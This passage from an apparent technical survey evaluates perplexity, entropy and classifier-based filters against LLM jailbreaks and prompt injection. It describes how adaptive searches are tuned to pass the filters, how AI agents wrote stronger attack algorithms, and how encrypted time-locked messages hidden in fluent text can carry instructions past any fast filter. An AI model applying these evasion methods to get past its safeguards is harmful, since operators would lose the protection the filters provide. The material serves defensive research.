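| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

After adapting to the filter, PRS, the best attack, lost only seven percentage points and was still more than three times as successful as any other attack. A conventional test would have missed this because it would have compared only the first two columns, where the filter stops PRS completely. The filter reduced the success of the fluent attacks only slightly, but their success rates were low even without it.

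The filter's effect varied widely between models. It cut the success of adapted PRS from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because the successful suffixes contained different kinds of pairs. On Llama 2, unmodified PRS relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the counted text, so the filter removed what made it work. On Llama 3.1, even the unmodified attack used mostly common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's developers had trained it to resist gibberish. If so, a gibberish filter adds least to models trained this way.

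A stricter threshold, which passed only 95% of natural text, was more effective. In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, adapted PRS rarely succeeded more than 25% of the time. But that threshold flags one harmless text in twenty, far too many for a system that blocks what it flags. The attack may also be improvable, since Boreiko and colleagues say it is probably not the best possible under a strict threshold.

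### A newer search and a stricter threshold

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) replaces GCG's gradients with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing word anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. The model proposes plausible words, and the search keeps those that score best on a combined objective of compliance and low perplexity. The attacker minimizes perplexity as part of the objective, as in the 2023 test, but here the candidates are readable before the search compares them.

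The filter scored the whole prompt with the protected model and blocked anything above the 90th percentile of real chat prompts, so it would flag about 10% of ordinary traffic. Each attack had at most one hour. Without the filter, the attack succeeded on 71% of 48 requests against Llama 3 70B, 85% against Llama 3 8B, 98% against Qwen 2.5 7B and 100% against Mistral 7B. The filter didn't change any of these rates, but it cut GCG's success rate from 69% to 0% on Qwen and from 77% to 0% on Mistral.

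Mistral complied with 25 of the 48 requests without any attack, which also shows why the plain-request baseline matters. The filter blocked two of those 25 plain requests but none of the successful prompts from the new search. A windowed filter would have been a harder test, but each word has to fit its neighbors, so the prompts are less likely to contain a strange stretch for it to catch.

### Twelve broken defenses, none of them a perplexity filter

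Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses of four kinds.

| Approach | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
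| A check the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| A check the attacker does not know about | MELON | 95% |

None of these filters is known to use perplexity, entropy or compressibility. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small neural networks trained to tell attacks from harmless text, while Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The study did not test an information-content filter, although people sometimes cite it as proof that every filter fails. The direct evidence on information-content filters comes from the experiments above.

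The study is still relevant because many of the successful attacks were ordinary sentences that presented the attacker's instruction as a company policy or a step needed to finish the user's task. The detectors missed them because nothing in them was obviously malicious. Their wording was not unusual either, so a perplexity filter would probably have missed them too.

The attackers also received each detector's confidence score, which helped them improve the candidates in their search. A real operator can usually hide this score, but if a perplexity filter uses a public scoring model, attackers can compute the score themselves.

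Defenders have four main replies to these results. They can flag text that is too predictable as well as text that is too unpredictable, use several scoring models, keep the scoring model secret, or argue that making attacks harder is enough.

### Flagging text that is too predictable

The adapted prompts in the Purple Problem had lower perplexity than every natural question, so a minimum perplexity threshold would have caught them. Repetition also lowers perplexity, as it did for GCG's unchanged placeholder. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that a planted document was normally less predictable than clean documents but became more predictable than them when the attacker repeated its text.

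The idea behind a two-sided threshold is the typical set. *CULT* (2022) defines it as the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy H, which is the average for the source as a whole:

$$H-\epsilon\;\le\;-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x_1,\ldots,x_n)\;\le\;H+\epsilon$$

If harmless prompts average 3 nats per token and ε is 1, a prompt passes with a perplexity between 7.4 and 55.

The lower limit adds little against an attacker who knows both limits, because the attacker can choose how much predictable text to add and stop before the perplexity falls too low. In the earlier example, a 40-token request at 3 nats per token and a 20-token suffix at 8 have a combined perplexity of 106. Adding 50 tokens at 1 nat each lowers it to 20, the same as the request alone. The counting bound allows at most 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, strings of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5 or less, so excluding them removes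 very few of the 10⁴⁰ that an upper limit of 100 might leave.

As with compression ratios, a lower limit on perplexity also causes false alarms, because standard contract clauses, form letters and famous quotations are all highly predictable. Detectors of AI-written text provide some indirect evidence, since they tend to treat predictable writing as machine-written. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that one such detector wrongly flagged 72% of scripted dialogue but only 5% of a collection of human-written answers.

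*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) compared a typicality test with a plain test for improbable data, using tables of numbers. The typicality test did better on one dataset but worse on every overall measure. The result may not carry over to prompts, but it shows that adding a second limit, on data that is too probable, can make a detector worse.

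*Amplifying, Not Learning* also points to a more basic problem with one-model scores. The best test would compare how probable a text is under each of two explanations. For a prompt filter, that is

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{attack})}{p(x\mid\text{harmless})}$$

A perplexity filter estimates how likely a prompt is to appear in ordinary text, but not how likely an attacker is to send it. This works while attacks are close to random strings, because an attacker is then about equally likely to send any of them. An adaptive attacker changes these probabilities by choosing different attacks, and a second perplexity threshold cannot detect the change.

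### Using several scoring models

An operator could score each prompt with several models and block it if any score is too high. Tests of the bigram filter, which uses word-pair counts, give this idea some support. Adapting PRS to that filter lowered the typical suffix's bigram perplexity from 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. Its perplexity under Llama 2 7B also fell, but only to 56,338, well above the 5,000 threshold Boreiko and colleagues used for a filter based on that model. Most of the adapted suffixes would therefore have failed a second check by Llama 2.

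The same researchers also adapted PRS to the Llama 2 filter, and it succeeded on 62% of 50 requests, the same rate as against the bigram filter. They adapted the attack to one filter at a time, so the success rate against both together is unknown. It would probably be only slightly lower, because a suffix that is predictable under Llama 2 usually consists of common word pairs too, and the two scores are correlated on natural text.

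This similarity limits how much adding more models helps. They all learn from much the same text and give low scores to ordinary writing, so a fluent attack passes them all. False alarms also accumulate, since two filters that each flag 0.5% of harmless prompts can together flag up to 1%.

Combining perplexity with a different kind of detector should help more. In a small experiment, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) combined a trained classifier with detectors based on writing style, resemblance to known attacks and fixed patterns. An attack designed against the writing-style detector cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 of the same prompts, and the set without the classifier caught 14. However, the attack was not designed to fool the full set. When Nasr and colleagues targeted combined detectors, their attacks got through.

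### Keeping the scoring model secret

The 2023 tests assumed that a company can hide its detection model, and secrecy does make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defense that runs an agent a second time with a hidden instruction and compares its actions across the two runs. Attackers who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew how it worked.

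A secret perplexity filter may protect even less, because an attacker can substitute a public model for the hidden one, though how well this works depends on the substitute. The scores above show that a Llama 2 filter would have rejected most suffixes adapted to the bigram table. But when Boreiko and colleagues tested the prompts adapted to a windowed Llama 2 filter on a whole-prompt filter they had not targeted, every prompt passed. A prompt that passes a filter using a good language model over short windows will probably pass most weaker or coarser filters too.

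The threshold is no easier to hide. Users can usually tell when a filter has blocked their message, so each attempt helps an attacker locate the limit. An attacker who wants to avoid attention can instead aim well below any threshold a service could use without blocking ordinary customers.

Hiding the protected model also gives only limited protection. Boreiko and colleagues took suffixes made for Llama 2 7B under various perplexity thresholds and tried them on GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 and three large open models. On most of these, tightening the threshold did not reduce the success rate much. The targets are now obsolete, but the experiment shows that an attack can meet a perplexity limit and still work on a model the attacker never inspected.

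A filter's operators have no reason to publish its settings, but they should plan around its success rate against an attacker who has guessed them.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Jain and colleagues argue that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs, even if it can't stop every attack. Boreiko and colleagues measured that increase on Llama 2 7B by counting floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), including those of any helper models. The last column is a rough conversion of these counts, assuming one A100 GPU at 40% of its top speed.

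| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median operations per request | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 minutes |
| Bigram, 8-token window | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 minutes |
| Llama 2 scoring its own input, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 31 minutes |

Both filters stopped about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Scoring with Llama 2 made the attack take almost seven times as much computation as with no filter, because a large model had to evaluate each candidate, which takes more work than a table lookup. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computation gives a false sense of security, since the final success rate was the same as with the table-lookup filter. Half an hour on one GPU is negligible by Nasr and colleagues' standard of a day on a cluster of GPUs.

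The extra computation still matters for some attackers. A person trying jailbreaks for amusement may not rent a GPU or install the software, and needing seven times the computation is significant for someone who needs a fresh attack for each of thousands of requests. It matters much less if one search produces a string that works on many requests, or if someone else publishes the result.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) describes a search that builds suffixes from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, usually choosing among 30 to 99 candidates at a time. The search needs no gradients and finds eight suffixes in about two minutes on one A100, with roughly 1/125 of the computation of a GCG search. The suffixes work on many requests and on larger models of the same family. When an attack counted as successful if any of the eight suffixes worked, a published perplexity filter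 reduced the success rate only from 76.9% to 76.0%, while GCG's fell from 64.7% to 1.0%.

Here, restricting the search to predictable text reduced the computation it needed. A perplexity threshold of 100 allows about a hundred candidates per token, which are quicker to examine than 32,000. The counting bound measures how much of the space a filter rules out, but an attacker can also use it to decide which part not to search.

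Any estimate of how much effort an attack takes also goes out of date as search methods improve. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones on a fixed computing budget. The agents then wrote and tested their own. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content, their best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' algorithms reached 100%, compared with 82%. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known methods.

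Those experiments placed no limit on perplexity, so they don't show how much better the agents would do against a filter. But the agents needed only a number to minimize, and perplexity is easy to add to that number. *Claudini* proposes making such automated searches the minimum test for any new defense. For a perplexity filter, that would mean giving the agents the scoring model and the threshold, and repeating the test as the agents improve.

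## Attacks in ordinary language and the search for subtler signals

Jailbreaks written as stories, role-play or arguments pass perplexity filters because they use ordinary sentences. The attacker needs no search program or knowledge of the filter. Researchers have responded by looking for subtler signals, such as a lasting change in the model's uncertainty partway through a prompt. These signals have improved detection of some machine-generated suffixes, but there is little evidence that they help against prompts written by people.

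### Why a story gets past the filter

Likelihood measures how a text is put together rather than what it asks for. For example, "Write a letter to my landlord explaining that the heating has failed" asks for help with an honest complaint. Replacing "explaining" with "pretending" turns it into a request for help with a lie, but the sentence is still grammatical. If each version has 12 tokens and "pretending" has 2 nats more surprisal than "explaining", the change raises the average surprisal by 0.17 nats and the perplexity by 18%. A typing error that adds 10 nats would raise the perplexity by 130%. Any threshold low enough to flag the dishonest request would therefore flag many honest ones.

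The invented scenario in a handwritten jailbreak consists of ordinary sentences, so it tends to lower the average surprisal and contains no unusual passage for a windowed perplexity check to detect. This is why Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught no handwritten jailbreaks, and a better threshold would not have helped. Automated attacks can also be fluent, usually because a language model writes the candidates or because the search rewards readable text.

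### An audit without a single perplexity alarm

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and it contains no short stretch whose removal would stop it from working. For their audit, published in August 2026, they gathered 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They tested these on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, each protected by several input-side defenses in turn. Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or not, and three people checked a sample of its classifications.

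The perplexity filter used a ten-token sliding window and five thresholds. Each prompt ran on each model at each threshold, for 3,000 records in all. None raised a perplexity alarm, and 346 (11.5%) were successful jailbreaks, compared with 13.3% with no defense. Since the perplexity check blocked nothing, the small drop must have another cause, such as random variation in the models' answers or the filter's additional check on token ratios.

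Pratap and colleagues call this "a deployment failure rather than a design failure". They argue that the filter works against the kind of attack it was built for, and that semantic jailbreaks are outside that scope. This is fair to the filter's designers, who had reported the limit themselves, but it is less reassuring for operators because they can't choose which attacks they face.

The audit's zero result applies only to semantic jailbreaks, which are defined partly by their ordinary perplexity, so it does not show what share of all jailbreaks a filter would miss. The audit also did not measure the filter's false alarms on harmless prompts, so the thresholds may have been more lenient than necessary. On the other hand, the attackers had made no effort to avoid the filter, since they had posted their prompts publicly without knowing which defense the prompts would face.

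The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defense. With no defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The other four defenses that screen single messages left the average success rate between 10.7% and 16.0%. One of them, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. It raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, perhaps because the changes made the model less likely to refuse.

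### Entropy instead of surprisal

Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for a signal in suffixes whose perplexity is normal. Their detector uses entropy, which describes the model's uncertainty before the next token appears:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\,\ln p(v\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is therefore the probability-weighted average surprisal of all the tokens that could come next, whereas surprisal depends on the token that does come next. In the three-word language, a model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has an entropy of 0.64 nats at every position. The surprisal is 0.22 if the next word is red and 2.30 if it is blue, but the entropy is 0.64 either way. A model that considers all three words equally likely has an entropy of 1.10.

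A search for a fluent suffix has to pick tokens to which the model assigns a fairly high probability, which keeps their surprisal low. But to have anything to optimize, it also needs several such tokens to choose from, and it has the most choice where the entropy of the model's predictions is high. A suffix could therefore have unremarkable surprisal and still consist largely of positions with unusually high entropy. Single high-entropy positions are common in harmless text as well, so the detector looks for a sustained rise in entropy.

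### Adding up small rises

The detector uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that Page published in 1954 for noticing when a process has drifted from its normal level. It works as follows:

1. The program runs the model over the fixed system prompt and records the entropy at each token. The median of these values, μ, is the baseline. To measure the normal spread, σ, it takes the median distance from μ and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A few odd tokens hardly affect either number.
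2. It standardizes the entropy at each token of the user's message:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

3. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and can't fall below zero:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

4. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h, and takes the token after the last zero as the probable start of the suffix.

The test is one-sided because the total accumulates only rises in entropy. At every token, the test subtracts a constant k, called the slack, so that small rises don't add up. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set k to 0 in their main experiments.

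For a short example, suppose that the system prompt has five tokens with entropies of 1.10, 1.70, 2.00, 2.54 and 3.20. The median is 2.00. The distances from it are 0.90, 0.30, 0, 0.54 and 1.20, with a median of 0.54, so σ is 0.80. With k = 0 and h = 5, a nine-token message might go like this:

| Token | Entropy | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
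| 4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Token 2 has the highest entropy in the message, but the total returns to zero two tokens later. From token 5 on, each value is only slightly high, but together they trigger an alarm at token 9, with the estimated start at token 5. A single-token threshold low enough to flag any of the last five tokens would also flag token 2.

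Realistic thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use h = 43.9 in their illustrations for Llama 2 7B. If the total is zero when the suffix starts, a 20-token suffix then has to average 2.2 spreads above the baseline to trigger an alarm, and a 44-token suffix has to average 1.0. The total climbs steeply on GCG suffixes and more gradually on the fluent ones.

Long messages can also cause false alarms. If a harmless text averages 0.1 spreads above the system prompt's entropy, its total reaches 44 after about 440 tokens. A positive slack would prevent this, but it made the detector less accurate on all six models tested.

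### How well the entropy detector works

The test used the same perplexity-matched benchmark as the comparison of window lengths. The main measure was F1, which, unlike F2, gives precision and recall equal weight. Half of the benchmark's prompts are attacks, so a filter that flags every prompt has an F1 of 0.67. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The windowed filter uses the best window length for each model.

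| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, entropy CUSUM | Ranking, windowed perplexity | Ranking, entropy CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 77% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 78% | 87% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 85% | 82% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 85% | 91% |

The improvement was clear on the Llama models and slight or absent on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and Qwen models. It also varied considerably between parts of the data. On Vicuna 13B, the entropy detector led by 0.03 in F1, but its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the five test portions.

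Most of the gain comes from adding up values over many tokens, and little of it from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the same CUSUM on surprisal for Llama 2 7B, F1 was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. A threshold on the highest single token, without accumulation, gave 0.73 for surprisal and 0.70 for entropy. They kept entropy because they could calibrate it on the system prompt. An operator who has a sample of harmless traffic should probably try surprisal first.

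Some of the gain may also come from message length. The benchmark matches the two groups by perplexity but not by number of tokens, and a running total has more chances to reach the threshold in a longer message. The reported variant with the highest F1 on every model uses a slack of −0.5, which adds half a unit to the total at every token, so length itself raises the total.

The detector is good at locating suffixes. On Llama 2 7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless prompts. For windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of alarms fell entirely inside a suffix, because many flagged windows straddled the start of the suffix or contained only harmless text.

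The detector still raises far too many false alarms to be used for blocking. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B with 724 attacks, it caught 84% of them and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about one alarm in 350 would be real. On harmless prompts chosen to have higher perplexity than the attacks, the detector flagged 18%, while a windowed filter flagged 99%. The detector is therefore less sensitive to unusual wording in harmless prompts, the windowed filter's main weakness. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using it to decide which prompts to send to a slower content classifier. In one simulation, this avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard without lowering its F1.

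The entropy detector lost its advantage over windowed perplexity on unfamiliar attacks. In each test, the researchers left one attack method out when setting the threshold, then tested on that method. F1 averaged 0.45 to 0.49 for the entropy detector and 0.47 to 0.51 for the windowed filter, though the windowed filter used the best window length for each test. Both scored lower partly because each test had only 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 harmless prompts, which reduces precision.

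Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test the entropy detector against adaptive attacks, meaning suffixes optimized to get past it, though some of their GCG suffixes had been optimized to get past Llama Guard. They acknowledge that an attacker could design suffixes that keep the entropy shift small. Anyone with the same model and system prompt could compute the running total and add it to the quantity the search minimizes, as attackers have done with perplexity. The results so far therefore don't show that the method is harder to evade than a windowed filter.

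The detector also requires a change partway through the message, and a role-play written in one style throughout has no suffix to create one. The benchmark contained no handwritten jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues report a related failure of CUSUM in conversations. They split harmful requests over four polite messages and ran a monitor that added up a harmfulness score after each one. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12% of those and 15% of the others. The scores came from a keyword list or a language model, not from entropy, but any signal would have the same problem when no single step looks worse than normal, because CUSUM would have nothing to add up.

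### Signals from inside the model

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measures entropy in the middle of the network instead of at its output. The method takes the model's internal state at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's state into token probabilities. This gives a provisional prediction at each position, and the entropies of these predictions form a sequence along the prompt. The paper's best score is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

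When the harmless prompts were everyday ones, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 94% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 76% of the time on Gemma 7B. When the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, the figures dropped to 35%, 35% and 44%, worse than guessing. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is structured, not whether it is harmful. The signal therefore has the same basic limitation as perplexity, although it comes from deeper in the model. The researchers did not check whether the harmful prompts worked as jailbreaks, and they leave adaptive attacks and a comparison with perplexity to future work.

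*TERM* (November 2026) is a defense that monitors the model while it writes its answer. It uses the entropy of attention, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. TERM compares this entropy with a baseline from the same prompt, subtracts a margin for harmless variation and adds up the deviations that persist. As the total grows, TERM weakens the changes that the model's layers make to its internal state. Because the baseline comes from the same prompt, an unusual but consistent writing style should not count as a deviation.

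### Removing the suspicious part

A defense can also delete the suspicious text and let the model answer what remains. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) does this with two small neural networks. The first splits the prompt into segments of about a sentence, without relying on punctuation. The second, a version of the language model BERT, labels each segment as ordinary or adversarial. To correct some likely mistakes, the program keeps a flagged segment that has ordinary segments on both sides, since a suffix should be at the end, and ignores segments that consist only of the word "question" or "answer". It then deletes whatever is still flagged, or issues a warning instead if the operator prefers.

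The method classifies text by learned patterns and does not compute perplexity. Khachaturov and Mullins trained the classifier on 52,000 ordinary instructions and about 419,000 adversarial suffixes. The suffixes came from GCG and from AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write similar strings. The two networks use 1.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the protected model runs only once per prompt.

After the deletion, the model receives the plain harmful request, and the defense depends on the model refusing it. The researchers left out the Vicuna models because these complied with 53.5% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. For the other models, they allowed up to 20 suffixes per request and counted the attack as successful if any suffix worked. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

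| Target and attack | No defense | With suffix filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AmpleGCG | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, newer AmpleGCG | 93.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, newer AmpleGCG | 18.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5, two attacks that use repetition to pass perplexity filters | 80 and 78 | 18 and 16 |

The last row comes from a sample of 50 requests. Repetition doesn't make the suffix look more like ordinary writing to the classifier, so the defense worked about as well as it did on the normal attacks.

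Deletion completely removed 76% of the suffixes, and in 3% of cases it removed the entire prompt. In one failure on GPT-3.5, two ordinary-looking words from the suffix remained and were enough to make the model comply. A partly removed attack can therefore still succeed, and the remaining text may have normal perplexity.

Deleting text also affects harmless users. On most standard tests, accuracy changed by about 1% or less in either direction. On WinoGrande, which asks the model to work out what a word refers to, it fell by 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9% for Mistral 7B. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, it fell by 3.4% and 3.0%, respectively. Accuracy probably fell because the filter removed parts of some questions. Unlike a user whose message is blocked, a user whose message is silently shortened may get a confident answer to a different question without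 knowing that something went wrong.

The tests used the same generators that supplied the training data, and no attacker optimized against the classifier. Khachaturov and Mullins also say that the defense may miss attacks without a recognizable suffix. The audit of semantic jailbreaks supports this. One defense it tested, Erase-and-Check, deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks the rest for harmful content. The jailbreaks had no harmful ending to cut off, and they succeeded 13.16% of the time whether the defense erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

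### If a detector were robust, a classifier could be too

A theorem about image classifiers partly explains why detectors have repeatedly failed against adaptive attackers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such changes is closely linked to classifying the altered image correctly, although researchers had often assumed that detection was easier.

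In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The theorem shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every altered version within distance ε/2. The classifier fails on no larger a share of images than the detector does.

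Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier uses the detector's label for x′. Otherwise, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds because x is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is correct. The same argument shows that a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

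The search would take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. A claim of robust detection should therefore be as surprising as the equivalent claim about classification. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One had reported 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best real one achieved 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

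The theorem helps identify implausible claims about detection, but it doesn't prove that detection is impossible. It also has two requirements that prompts don't easily meet. The distance between inputs must have a valid measure, and changes within the allowed distance must not alter the correct label. Counting edited words gives a valid distance, but a single edit can change the correct label, as when it turns the honest letter to the landlord into a dishonest one. Writing a new story around a request is also far more than a small change. The theorem fits best when an attacker may add only a few tokens to a long request without changing its meaning. If a system could correctly label or reject every such prompt, a classifier of harmful requests that resists half as many changed tokens would also have to exist. A perplexity filter alone doesn't assign these labels, so the result applies only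 to the filter together with the model or classifier behind it.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there are language models that no fast prompt filter can protect. They put no limit on how far an attack may be from a normal prompt. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, they describe a second source that generates prompts about as fast. These prompts make a specially constructed model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than this model can tell the two sources apart.

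The proof relies on hiding a message in the random choices that produce a text. A program that samples text from a language model uses random bits to pick each token. Good encryption looks random, so replacing those bits with an encrypted message produces text that is almost indistinguishable from other text from the same source. This is arithmetic coding in reverse, with the encrypted message as the compressed file and the prompt as its decompressed form. The constructed model runs the process backward to recover the bits, decrypts the message and follows the instructions in it.

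The filter could do the same if it could find the key. To prevent this, the attacker puts the key in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The version in the proof requires computing

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

where n is the product of two large primes. The attacker knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as mathematicians know, has to square a number t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The attacker chooses t so that the model has time to finish and the filter doesn't.

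Perplexity cannot detect such prompts. A small scoring model is one of the fast filters that the theorem covers, so any threshold would flag the hidden messages and the harmless prompts at practically the same rate. Windowed perplexity, compression ratios and entropy sums from a small model would also fail, because they all measure how a text differs from normal text, and no fast program can find a difference here.

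The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough to carry the message. At 3 nats per token, a text carries about 4.3 bits per token, so with a 2,048-bit n the puzzle alone would take roughly a thousand tokens. Finally, the theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and can't examine the model's internals, which is true of most perplexity filters that use a separate small model.

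The least realistic assumption is that the model recovers hidden bits, solves the puzzle and obeys the result. No ordinary chatbot is known to do this. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any current model is impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behavior is contrived, but reply that attackers have exploited weaknesses in cryptography that at first seemed just as artificial.

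Enciphered requests are a simpler version of the same problem. Today's ciphers leave obvious traces, such as few characters per token, but the proof shows that a better encoding can leave none.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that run for as long as the model or longer, if the attacker and the model share a secret key or the model has a public one. Either arrangement would require a model that cooperates with attackers, perhaps because someone tampered with its training. They also consider filters that, like suffix filtering, rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. These also fail if the hidden message can survive the rewriting, which requires watermarks that withstand the same edits. No watermark of this kind has been fully proven yet.

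## Screening retrieved documents and tool outputs

An agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) reads not only its user's messages but also web pages, e-mails and records in which an outsider may have planted instructions. A filter can compute the perplexity of this outside text before the model reads it, as it does for a prompt.

Retrieved documents and tool outputs are in some ways easier to screen than user messages. The software can identify which text came from a tool and score it alone, so the system prompt and the user's message don't dilute a strange string. The content is also often more predictable than a user's message, which may be about anything. For example, a request for an order record should return an order record.

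Screening tool outputs is difficult because harmless ones vary more than harmless prompts do. They include tables, code, markup, tracking numbers and error messages. Munirathinam adds that false alarms are especially harmful here because they silently make the agent less useful. The user sees a poor answer and has no message to rephrase.

### What normal content looks like

HTML tags follow strict patterns, so they should be easy to predict and probably lower a web page's average surprisal, making the page look more normal than its text is. Superficial formatting can affect other automatic filters too. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran machine-generated pages meant to trap web crawlers through filters for cleaning training data. Adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. Scoring only a page's visible text would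 avoid the markup problem but miss instructions in comments and metadata, which some agents also read. It is safer to score everything the model will receive and leave the tags out of the average.

Even clean prose varies widely in perplexity. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* compared passages from a question-answering collection with planted passages that an evolutionary search had optimized. The clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted ones clustered around 12.2. Perplexity separated the two groups little better than chance. On financial texts, the planted passages were more fluent than the clean ones, so a threshold on high perplexity missed every planted passage.

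Large collections also contain many harmless outliers. *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered individual documents to manipulate a search system, which raised their perplexity in every case. Yet none had higher perplexity than the highest-scoring original document in its collection of about 50,000, and most scored below the top 100, so deleting the 100 highest-scoring documents would still leave most of the altered ones.

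An operator therefore needs harmless examples from the agent's own tools to set a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how to collect them. Two agent test suites, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, in an environment with no planted attacks, and recorded the outputs exactly as an agent would receive them. This gave 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

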